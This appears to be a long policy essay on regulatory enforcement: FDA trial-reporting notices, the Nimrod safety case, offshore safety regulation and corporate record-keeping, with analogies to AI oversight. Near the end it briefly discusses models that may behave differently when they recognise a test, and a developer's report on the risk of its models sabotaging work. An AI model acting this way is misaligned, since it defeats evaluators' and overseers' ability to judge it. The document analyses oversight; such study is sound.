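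### Few notices and no fines

The FDA sent its first Notice of Noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the Act. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October, which would bring the total to at least ten.

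There is no evidence of fines before 2021 for failing to report clinical trial results. *The TrialsTracker*, which introduced an automated ranking of sponsors in 2016, noted that the FDA had never imposed one.

The process can be slow even for the few sponsors that receive a notice. In December 2023, the FDA wrote to Mezzion Pharma about missing results from a trial in adolescents with a serious heart defect. The formal notice followed 15 months later (FDA, 2025). In January 2026, the FDA told Mezzion that the company appeared to have dealt with the problem, and the agency's list shows no fine.

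Pre-notices are more common. Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain all 58 that the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. Most went to companies, and none went to a federal agency. By April 2026 the total had reached 232, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA therefore sent three times as many in those five years as in the previous eight, but still very few compared with the number of overdue trials.

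Ramachandran and colleagues report that the FDA found cases through complaints and its inspections of research sites. It could instead work through the registry's list of overdue trials. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for more enforcement, the FDA replied in 2024 that it preferred voluntary compliance because legal action "can be resource intensive and time-consuming" (quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills). The group had also asked the agency to publish its pre-notices, which it now does (FDA 2024).

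The threat of a fine could be working despite the lack of fines, because sponsors that post their results after getting a letter avoid the penalty. The larger problem is that the procedure lets sponsors wait without being fined. A sponsor can miss the deadline by three years, ignore the pre-notice, post its results 29 days after the formal notice and probably owe nothing. A sponsor that would rather delay therefore has little financial reason to act before the first letter arrives, and sponsors of most overdue trials never get one.

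### The messages of March 2026

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, without starting formal proceedings. These trials seemed to lack results, or had results that had not passed the National Library of Medicine's quality control. The agency asked for voluntary compliance and described the messages as an extra step before it considered further action. It does not appear to have published how many recipients have responded since then.

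More than 90% of the 57 sponsors that received a pre-notice from the FDA about missing results had posted them by August 2021, Ramachandran and colleagues found. Those that responded typically took about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive a formal notice all posted their results within a month. The size of the letters' effect is uncertain, because the FDA did not choose these sponsors at random and some might have posted their results anyway. But it is unlikely that so many sponsors with overdue results were all about to post them when the letter arrived.

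Ordinary reminders have had a much smaller effect. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a randomised trial from 2014 in which Maruani and colleagues emailed researchers to remind them that they had to post their results. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the reminder group had results on the registry, compared with 14% in the other group. In a similar German study, researchers completed their draft registrations for 11% of trials after an email and 4% without one.

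If the FDA's 2026 messages worked as well as Maruani's emails, they added results for about 300 of the 3,000 trials. If recipients responded as they did to pre-notices, about 2,700 trials now have results. The true figure is probably between the two, because the messages came from an agency that can impose fines but, unlike pre-notices, did not begin a formal process that leads to a fine.

### Public rankings and pressure from Parliament

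Anyone can read the registry, so outsiders can press sponsors to report their results. The Bennett Institute's website at the University of Oxford, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. It also compares the fines the US government could have imposed with those it has claimed. DeVito and colleagues, who set up the ranking, hoped such public audits would help until regulators enforced the law. The audits have not been enough to get all overdue results reported in the United States, though reporting might have been worse without them.

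A similar ranking had more effect in Britain, where politicians took it up. European rules required sponsors of drug trials to post results on a European registry within a year, but many universities ignored this requirement. In January 2019, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, telling them to post their missing results by the summer. The chair also announced a public hearing where those that persistently failed to comply would have to explain themselves.

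Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 major universities. The average university had posted results for 29% of its due trials in October 2018 and 91% by June 2021. These averages exaggerate the change, because a university with one due trial counts as much as one with 61. If we pool all the trials, the share with results still rose from 51% to 93%.

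The number of trials the registry showed as due also more than tripled, from 232 to 796. Some of these will have finished after 2018, but universities may also have marked old trials as complete for the first time.

Two comparisons suggest that the committee's letters caused much of the improvement. A separate assessment of 26 major European research institutions, most of which no British committee had written to, found an average reporting rate of only 28%. British universities also did not become more open in general. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had not posted results for 89.6% of their due trials on the American registry. The committee's letters did not cover that registry, and American law applied to only four of the trials.

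Neither comparison is perfect. Campaigners and academics were pressing British universities at the same time, and some universities may have feared future fines because the committee's inquiry had discussed sanctions. Keestra and colleagues suggest that universities cleared their backlog to meet the committee's deadline without always fixing the cause. In 2020, six of the 20 universities still had no policy requiring researchers to post drug trial results on the European registry.

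Campaigners have since tried public pressure on the European Medicines Agency. After a study found that half of Europe's drug trials were violating a new transparency law, 20 health groups wrote to the agency in June 2026. The agency now publishes every quarter the share of due trials with missing results, and the registry sends sponsors automatic reminders, according to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. The latest share was below 10%. A sponsor that posts its results late has violated the law but no longer has missing results, so these figures do not show that violations fell from 50% to 10%.

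### Why companies usually do better than universities

In most studies, drug companies post trial results more often than universities do, although many people expected companies to be the worst offenders because they lose money when a trial goes badly. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of posting on time were about three times those of non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. The government had the lowest rate, meeting the deadline for 31.4% of its own trials.

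The gap between private-sector and public-sector trials is wider in France. For trials that ended in 2021, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

Experience seems to matter more than whether a sponsor is commercial. The odds of posting on time were about 12 times higher for sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Tidmarsh's explanation is that large companies have departments to meet such deadlines, whereas many universities leave it to individual researchers. Large companies also deal with the FDA constantly and have a reputation to protect, so caution could also contribute to their record.

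There is some direct evidence that organisation affects compliance. Stanford University set up a central office and began sending regular compliance reports to heads of department. Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018), in *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, describe a "dramatic turnaround" in compliance over 17 months. In Germany, Franzen, Carlisle and colleagues (2023), in *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*, note that research institutions often do not know how transparent their trials are.

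Lawyers who advise sponsors also blame disorganisation. Wicks and Clissold mention missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that sponsors may not know about the duty or may forget it. They add that sponsors tend to focus on publishing in a journal, so some of the missing results may be available there. These lawyers have clients to defend, but a missing entry does not always mean that the sponsor is hiding a result.

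Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the 2026 messages, instead accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. One of DeVito and colleagues' findings is consistent with this. Companies hurried to post results as the deadline approached, but once a trial was overdue, they were less likely than non-commercial sponsors to post its results at all. Some of the companies that never posted may have gone out of business, and others may have wanted to hide the results.

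Lack of staff cannot be the whole reason sponsors fail to post results, because most of those that got a pre-notice from the FDA then posted theirs, typically within about three weeks. It seems more likely that posting is a low priority until someone with authority asks about a particular trial. An FDA letter reminds the sponsor of the duty, makes a fine more likely and may bring the problem to senior managers' attention. No study has separated these effects, so we can't tell how well the letters would work if the FDA couldn't impose fines.

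The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, can also withhold grants from researchers who fail to report, and many universities depend on those grants. As of 2021, it had historically declined to take enforcement action on its own, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. A government audit criticised its oversight in 2022, and the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations. A credible threat to a university's grants might well work better than a fine that nobody has ever paid, but there is no good measure yet of the letters' effect.

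### Whether the posted results are true

All these compliance rates measure whether a sponsor posted results, and a sponsor could post false ones on time. DeVito and colleagues did not check the quality of the posted results, though they cite earlier research that found that entries on the American registry were generally good and often more complete than journal articles.

The FDA can also issue a notice to a sponsor that knowingly submits false or misleading information. But of the 58 pre-notices it sent up to April 2021, 57 were about missing results and one was about a missing registration, so they don't show how sponsors respond to accusations of submitting false information. Such a case would also be much harder to prove, because anyone can see an empty entry, while the editors of *Anaesthesia* usually needed data on individual patients to find invented measurements.

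When companies submit certain marketing applications, they must also certify that they have complied with the registry's requirements. Knowingly submitting a false certification is a crime, but prosecution is highly unlikely, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*.

Pressure to post results may encourage sponsors to submit incomplete ones. Bruckner writes that European regulators do not appear to check whether the documents contain everything the law requires, and that earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data. A ranking that counts only missing results would give a sponsor full credit for such a document.

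Outsiders could similarly rank AI companies by whether they had published the safety frameworks and model reports that SB 53 requires. The summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, so only California's Office of Emergency Services would know if one was late. A letter from that office might well get a company to submit a missing summary within three weeks, but the company could write it without having monitored anything.

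## Safety cases and whether a reviewer can tell a sound one from a hollow one

A regulator can get a missing document filed by sending a letter, but somebody then has to judge whether the document is any good. Many regulators of dangerous industries have dealt with this problem for decades because they ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms need one to operate, and frontier AI developers have begun to refer to safety cases in their policies. The company that writes a safety case usually wants permission to run the system, so it has a reason to make a weak argument look strong.

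### How a safety case can mislead without a false sentence

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the writer has to define both terms. The user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this common British standard, a company must keep reducing a risk until going further would cost too much for the benefit.

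The writer then works through the hazard log, a list of what could go wrong. The log for this pump has three entries: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection from the pump. The writer makes a separate claim about each hazard and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For low blood sugar, the manufacturer might cite tests in which the pump cut off the insulin before an overdose.

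Unlike a tax auditor, a reviewer of the pump's safety case has no correct figure to compare it with. The reviewer could check every sentence, find them all true and still reach the wrong conclusion. If nobody thought of electric shock, for example, it wouldn't be in the hazard log, and the manufacturer could truthfully state that it had dealt with every hazard in the log. The overdose tests might be genuine but come from a pump with older software, or the user's guide might define routine use so narrowly that few patients use the pump that way.

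Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to an argument like this. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the safety case describes as impossible. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence, such as the tests on older software, doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. A reviewer can find some rebuttals by searching incident reports, but to undercut an argument, the reviewer has to understand the pump well enough to know what is missing.

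A regulator would also find it hard to punish a weak argument under a ban on false statements. The evidence in most safety cases makes the conclusion probable without proving it, so competent engineers can disagree about whether it is enough. A company that left out the risk of electric shock could say it honestly hadn't thought of it, and that might well be a complete defence under a law with a good-faith exemption, such as California's SB 53.

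### How the Nimrod safety case was written and signed

On September 2, 2006, a British military reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led a two-year inquiry into the loss for the defence secretary. The result was the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

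The most likely cause of the Nimrod's loss was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Designers created the danger in three steps. They fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot ducting in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fuel probably met the pipe, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

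Three organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave concluded that if these organisations had done the work with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost.

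The hazard log listed the hot pipe as Hazard H73, but BAE had not properly assessed it and had left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". Across the log, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The Review found that BAE's chief airworthiness engineer cared most about producing "an impressive-looking set of reports on time", as quoted in The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

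QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The MOD had a relatively junior employee manage the project with too little supervision, and its team did not read the reports carefully either. The team classified H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". The Independent reported that the MOD's safety manager later realised he had overlooked some matters, but he covered up the mistakes instead of telling his superiors.

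Some of this was dishonest, but many of the people involved seem to have believed the conclusion they were signing. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and they assumed it was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a formality. A burst in the same ducting on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not change their minds. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have questioned the assumption, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed.

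Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases and called the result "paper safety". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists a dozen of them. Consultants wrote long documents about equipment they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and argued that the equipment was safe without asking how it might be unsafe. In a few cases, secretaries at the consulting firms prepared the document.

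### Whether more audits or heavier penalties would have exposed it

Part of the Nimrod failure would have been easy to catch. Many of the open hazards in BAE's reports had only a vague recommendation for "further work", so even one competent, careful reader should have noticed that the job was unfinished.

A second signature would not have helped, because the safety case already had QinetiQ's, which readers would have taken as evidence that an independent expert had checked the work. The Review also criticised the MOD for failing to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Such an audit could have helped, but Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine how the document was produced rather than whether its argument was right. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that BAE had delivered its reports, the meetings had taken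 place and the adviser had signed, all without checking the argument.

Railway experts had described the same weakness several years earlier, at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground. He thought they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. More recently, the safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae studied the corrections companies had to make after safety audits and found that they dealt with paperwork more often than with hazards. Such audits make the record tidier, which may give later readers too much confidence in it.

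Inspectors can even miss statements that are plainly untrue. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a British butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher's food safety plan mentioned quality awards that did not exist and claimed that meat cooled faster than is physically possible. It also did not cover the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected him noticed none of this, although they could have checked the awards by telephone and the cooling times with a thermometer.

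H73 was harder to judge than the awards. To see that "Tolerable" was wrong, an auditor had to know that fuel could reach the pipe, that the pipe was hot enough to ignite it, and that nothing in that bay would put the fire out. An auditor could have learned these facts by asking an engineer who worked on the aircraft or by inspecting the aircraft, but not from the form where the team recorded its decision.

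A heavier penalty after an accident would probably have made little difference, because people who are convinced that an aircraft is safe have little reason to fear a penalty that follows only if it crashes. In the earlier example of an AI company that skips oversight, the necessary sanction was about $1.67 billion. If its managers had believed the chance of harm was 0.01% instead of 2%, it would have had to be about $333 billion. A penalty for delivering an unfinished safety case, such as refusing to pay for it, would not have depended on how safe people thought the aircraft was, but someone at the MOD would have had to read the safety case before imposing it.

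The penalties were light. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that the widows won £15 million from the MOD after a long legal battle, and that military investigators believed they had enough evidence to charge an officer. No charge followed. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reported that the officer answered "no comment" to every question. Trish Knight, whose son died in the crash, said an investigator had told her that nearly everyone the investigators approached refused to help, and that BAE staff had sent identical letters declining to take part. BAE replied that its employees had no legal obligation to take part. The company had accepted responsibility for failings in following its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*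 (2009).

Haddon-Cave's inquiry got much further than the criminal investigation, which suggests that the threat of prosecution can keep investigators from getting the testimony they need. Its members also had an advantage over the reviewers in 2004, because they knew where the fire had started and could turn straight to H73 and trace who had handled it. A reactive audit may therefore be much better than a review beforehand at exposing a hollow safety case, though this one began only after 14 people had died.

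*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted that the MOD accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, including a new independent regulator for military aviation. The Review recommended keeping safety cases, but making them short and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

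### Leveson's case against safety cases, and the replies

The Nimrod became important evidence in an American dispute over offshore safety rules. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* reports that after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, there were calls for the United States to replace its detailed offshore rules with something closer to the British system. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the presidential commission on the oil spill, studied safety cases in depth because so many people were recommending them. She ended up arguing against a regulatory system based on them.

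Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, because engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. In testimony to the US Senate, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she used the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

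Other specialists disagree about how serious the bias is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of it. In *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin responds to the suggestion that regulators also adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same problem. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that submitted the same evidence about the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety case assessors, and reports no systematic bias in the assessors. All of this is professional experience, and none of these writers reports an experiment that counted reviewers' mistakes on a set of sound and unsound safety cases.

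The most detailed reply to Leveson came from Peter Wilkinson, a consultant then advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. In a review of Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and argues that this is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on a regulator who rigorously challenges what the company has written. Wilkinson also points out that detailed rules can mislead in much the same way, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

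Wilkinson thinks Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod safety case, which was a seriously flawed version of the method. The objection is reasonable because the MOD owned the aircraft, commissioned the case and policed its airworthiness, so there was no independent regulator to reject the document. The Nimrod is therefore much better evidence about safety cases that nobody challenges than about those a regulator examines. Wilkinson was not neutral either, having helped to develop both the British and the Australian offshore systems.

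Both sides agree that hardly anyone has tested safety cases properly. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report finding very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money would. The main study they found relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their criticism carries some weight because they write from the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method.

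Habli and colleagues also explain why better evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to get. Companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data. A proper comparison would need two similar projects, one with a safety case and one without, and no manager is likely to pay for a second safety process just to help researchers. They therefore propose studying how a safety case is supposed to help, step by step, and testing that account against rival explanations. For example, if the benefit comes from making engineers think harder about their system, researchers could observe whether they do. In that case, automating the writing would be a mistake.

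*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and called for evidence about the effectiveness and cost of safety cases. Some researchers have tried to help reviewers by calculating a numerical confidence level for a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually demonstrated them with a single example that produced a plausible number.

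### What North Sea accidents can and cannot show

Britain's offshore oil industry seems the obvious place to look for evidence that could settle the argument over safety cases. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations requiring them took effect on May 31, 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator.

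The two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from what followed. Leveson's paper said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for this and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021) said that the North Sea's recurring major accidents had stopped. It also cited an estimate that the accidents avoided would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases and the engineering work they led to. That estimate relies on the disputed assumption that accidents would otherwise have continued at their historical rate.

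Major accidents are so rare that a long quiet period may be partly luck. Zotov's paper appeared 28 years after the new regulations. If major accidents had previously happened once every 20 years on average, and nothing had changed, there would still be about a 25% chance of going 28 years without one. If they had happened once every ten years, the chance would be about 6%, and once every five years, less than 1%. So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which earlier accidents one counts.

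Even if the improvement was real, safety cases may not have caused it. Zotov writes that the platforms had no safety systems as such before Piper Alpha, so almost any serious effort might have helped. The 167 deaths there also gave companies a reason to improve. The HSE figures that Wilkinson cites start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations took effect, so they cannot be used to compare the years before and after.

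Smaller accidents happen often enough to measure, but they may be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. The campaigning magazine Hazards used HSE data to show that major injuries offshore rose from 106.3 per 100,000 workers in 2008/09 to 188 in 2009/10, while oil and gas releases rose from 61 to 85. Wilkinson argues that injury rates don't track the risk of a disaster, since most injuries have nothing to do with explosions. The releases are more worrying because escaping gas can catch fire. But a one-year rise doesn't show whether the platforms would have been safer under a different system.

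A 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra for the HSE, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Opinions were more mixed on whether they improved the wider safety culture, and some companies doubted they were worth the cost. The study reviewed literature on perceived benefits, so it is better evidence of what the industry believed than of how many accidents safety cases prevented.

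### When the regulator has to say yes first

Offshore operators write their safety cases knowing that a regulator can stop them from operating. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes the British system, in which a team of specialists examines the document and may visit the installation to check that it matches. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, it becomes legally binding, and operating the installation in any other way is an offence. Inspectors then continue to check whether the controls work in practice.

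The prospect of this examination seems to have led some companies to change their installations as well as their paperwork. When one company heard that the rules were coming, it built separate living quarters, linked to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge, so that workers would be further from a possible explosion. Another discovered while writing its safety case that long stretches of pipe on a 1970s platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. A former regulator chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but it is hard to see why a company would build separate living quarters only to improve its paperwork.

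Requiring approval beforehand makes the sanction needed in the earlier example much smaller, because the regulator examines every record without waiting for harm. If the regulator recognises 30% of hollow safety cases and never rejects a sound one, a rejection needs to cost the company only about $16.7 million to outweigh the $5 million it saves by skipping the work. When inspections follow accidents, the figure is $1.67 billion. Delaying an oil platform or a new AI model could easily cost $16.7 million, so the regulator might not need to fine anyone.

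However, the regulator has to be able to tell sound safety cases from hollow ones. If it also rejected 20% of the sound ones, the necessary cost would rise to $50 million, because doing the work would lower the chance of rejection by only ten percentage points. If it rejected both kinds equally often, no cost would be high enough, because careful companies would be inspected as often as the others.

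The offshore regulator's experience suggests that reading a safety case is not enough to judge whether it is sound. Wilkinson reports that inspectors often found differences between the safety case and the installation. Some documents made poor installations look better than they were, and some made well-run installations look worse. Visits gave inspectors a second source, as French charity receipts did for the tax office, though each visit required people who understood the machinery.

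Reviewers need training and enough time. Sujan and colleagues found that both regulators and companies struggled when they first moved from detailed rules to safety cases, partly because neither had much experience with them. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems in safety cases and another on the shortcomings that the Nimrod Review identified.

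At the other extreme, some safety cases are what Haddon-Cave called "shelf-ware", documents that nobody consults after the final signature. They may be worse than no safety case, because managers who know a thick report exists may feel less need to ask questions. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Review concluded that the MOD and QinetiQ had failed to ask "intelligent questions" about the Nimrod.

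### What outside reviewers of AI safety arguments can see

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a company releases a model. The company therefore decides what its safety argument has to show, and usually who may check it. In some ways this makes the argument closer to the Nimrod aircraft's safety case than to an oil platform's.

Many safety cases rest on claims about what a model cannot do. A developer might claim that a model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself and cite tests in which it failed. The results could be accurate but fail to support the claim if the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools, or if the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. A reader can rarely settle these undercutting challenges from the published results, so somebody has to see how the developer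 ran the tests.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had some of this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR could run its own tests on the model, and OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, the working that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, but METR had no independent means of checking those answers. METR judged that the threats it considered were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, but said that this conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

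In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its own models would sabotage the company's work or other people's. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the overall conclusion, but objected to some of the reasoning and evidence. METR's review is more useful than a signature because readers can see which steps an outsider found weak. It also shows how much can depend on judgement, since a reviewer may reject part of an argument and still think the conclusion is right. No ban on false statements would apply to the parts METR rejected.

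Both reviews took place with the developer's permission, and a developer that expected a harsh verdict could have refused. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Under the statute, auditors must check compliance, but it is not clear that they must also judge whether the framework's argument for safety is sound. If a company's framework left out a hazard, as the insulin pump's log left out electric shock, even a thorough auditor could correctly report that the company had done everything it promised.

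## How the prospect of inspection changes what gets written down

An auditor who checks whether an AI company kept its promises has to work with the promises and records that exist, and the company decides most of what they contain. In the earlier calculations, a company could do the oversight, admit a gap, or lie. A company that fears inspection can also write less, write vaguely, or write for a court that might later read the document. None of these requires a false statement, so a penalty for false records won't prevent them.

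### Investigations run through lawyers

The best evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks, because a company that has been attacked usually investigates while expecting its customers to sue. In the United States, two rules can keep parts of that investigation out of a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts a lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because someone expects a lawsuit.

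To qualify for either, companies organise the investigation around their lawyers:

1. The company calls an outside law firm, which chooses the security investigators.
2. The law firm signs the investigators' contract, usually alongside the company, and the contract describes their work as support for legal advice.
3. The investigators report to the lawyers, who decide which employees hear the findings.
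4. The lawyers often ask for a phone call or a few slides instead of a final report.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

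When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped to word it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days because the lawyers did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of recommendations. If a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, anyone who sued after the next attack could use the list to argue that one of the other six might have prevented it.

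A 2020 federal court ruling seems to have led data breach investigators to write far fewer reports. The court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and no more than 25% did afterwards. These figures are one person's recollection, but other lawyers described the same change.

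Several lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company's defences had been good than when they had been terrible. An inspector who read only the finished reports would therefore see too few of the worst failures.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Some interviewees suspected that law firms specialising in cyberattacks exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. The lawyers' edits may also have made some documents more accurate. The lawyers complained that security firms filled their assessments with red warnings to frighten clients into buying more services.

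AI companies also use law firms for sensitive inquiries. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and then reinstated him, the law firm WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The company published a summary of the outcome, but readers could not check WilmerHale's conclusion against the documents.

### Deleting records, and what courts do about it

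A company can also limit what an inspector finds by deleting records early. If its software erases staff messages after 30 days, a complaint made 45 days after an incident comes too late to recover the messages sent that day. The policy applied to everyone, so no employee had to decide to destroy anything embarrassing. Short retention periods also have honest purposes, such as protecting privacy, so a bad motive is hard to prove.

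Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, American courts require it to preserve relevant records, even if that means switching off automatic deletion. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the lost electronic records can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

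Judges don't always use these powers. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees turned on chat history, and the company left this setting in place during lawsuits over its market power. In 2023 the judge in Epic Games' case told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. In 2024 another judge criticised the same practice in the US government's case but imposed no sanction.

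The duty to preserve records makes it hard for a company to both claim privilege and delete its logs. Claiming work-product protection for an investigation implies that the company expected a lawsuit, so its opponent can argue that it should have stopped deleting logs from the date the protection began. Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. An opponent can still demand the server logs and question employees about what happened, but may have to pay an expert to work out what the company's investigators already know.

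These rules do little when nobody wrote a report in the first place, because Rule 37(e) concerns the loss of information that once existed, and a company is generally free not to create a record unless another law requires it. The rules are also weak when harm comes to light late, because a company that had no reason to expect a lawsuit may already have lawfully deleted its logs. California's SB 53 often permits this, since it imposes no general duty to keep the logs behind a company's published summaries.

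European law makes it harder for an AI developer to defend itself in court if it has deleted its logs. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a presumption in the EU's Product Liability Directive for cases where an AI system is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty explaining how it caused the harm. If the victim shows that the system likely caused the harm, the court presumes that it did, and the developer has to rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs.

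Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, wants American courts to go further and presume that a developer was negligent unless it can document that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. That would give companies a strong reason to keep records. But courts would need to judge whether the work behind the documents was any good, or companies would learn to produce paperwork like the Nimrod safety case.

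### Vague promises and crowded logs

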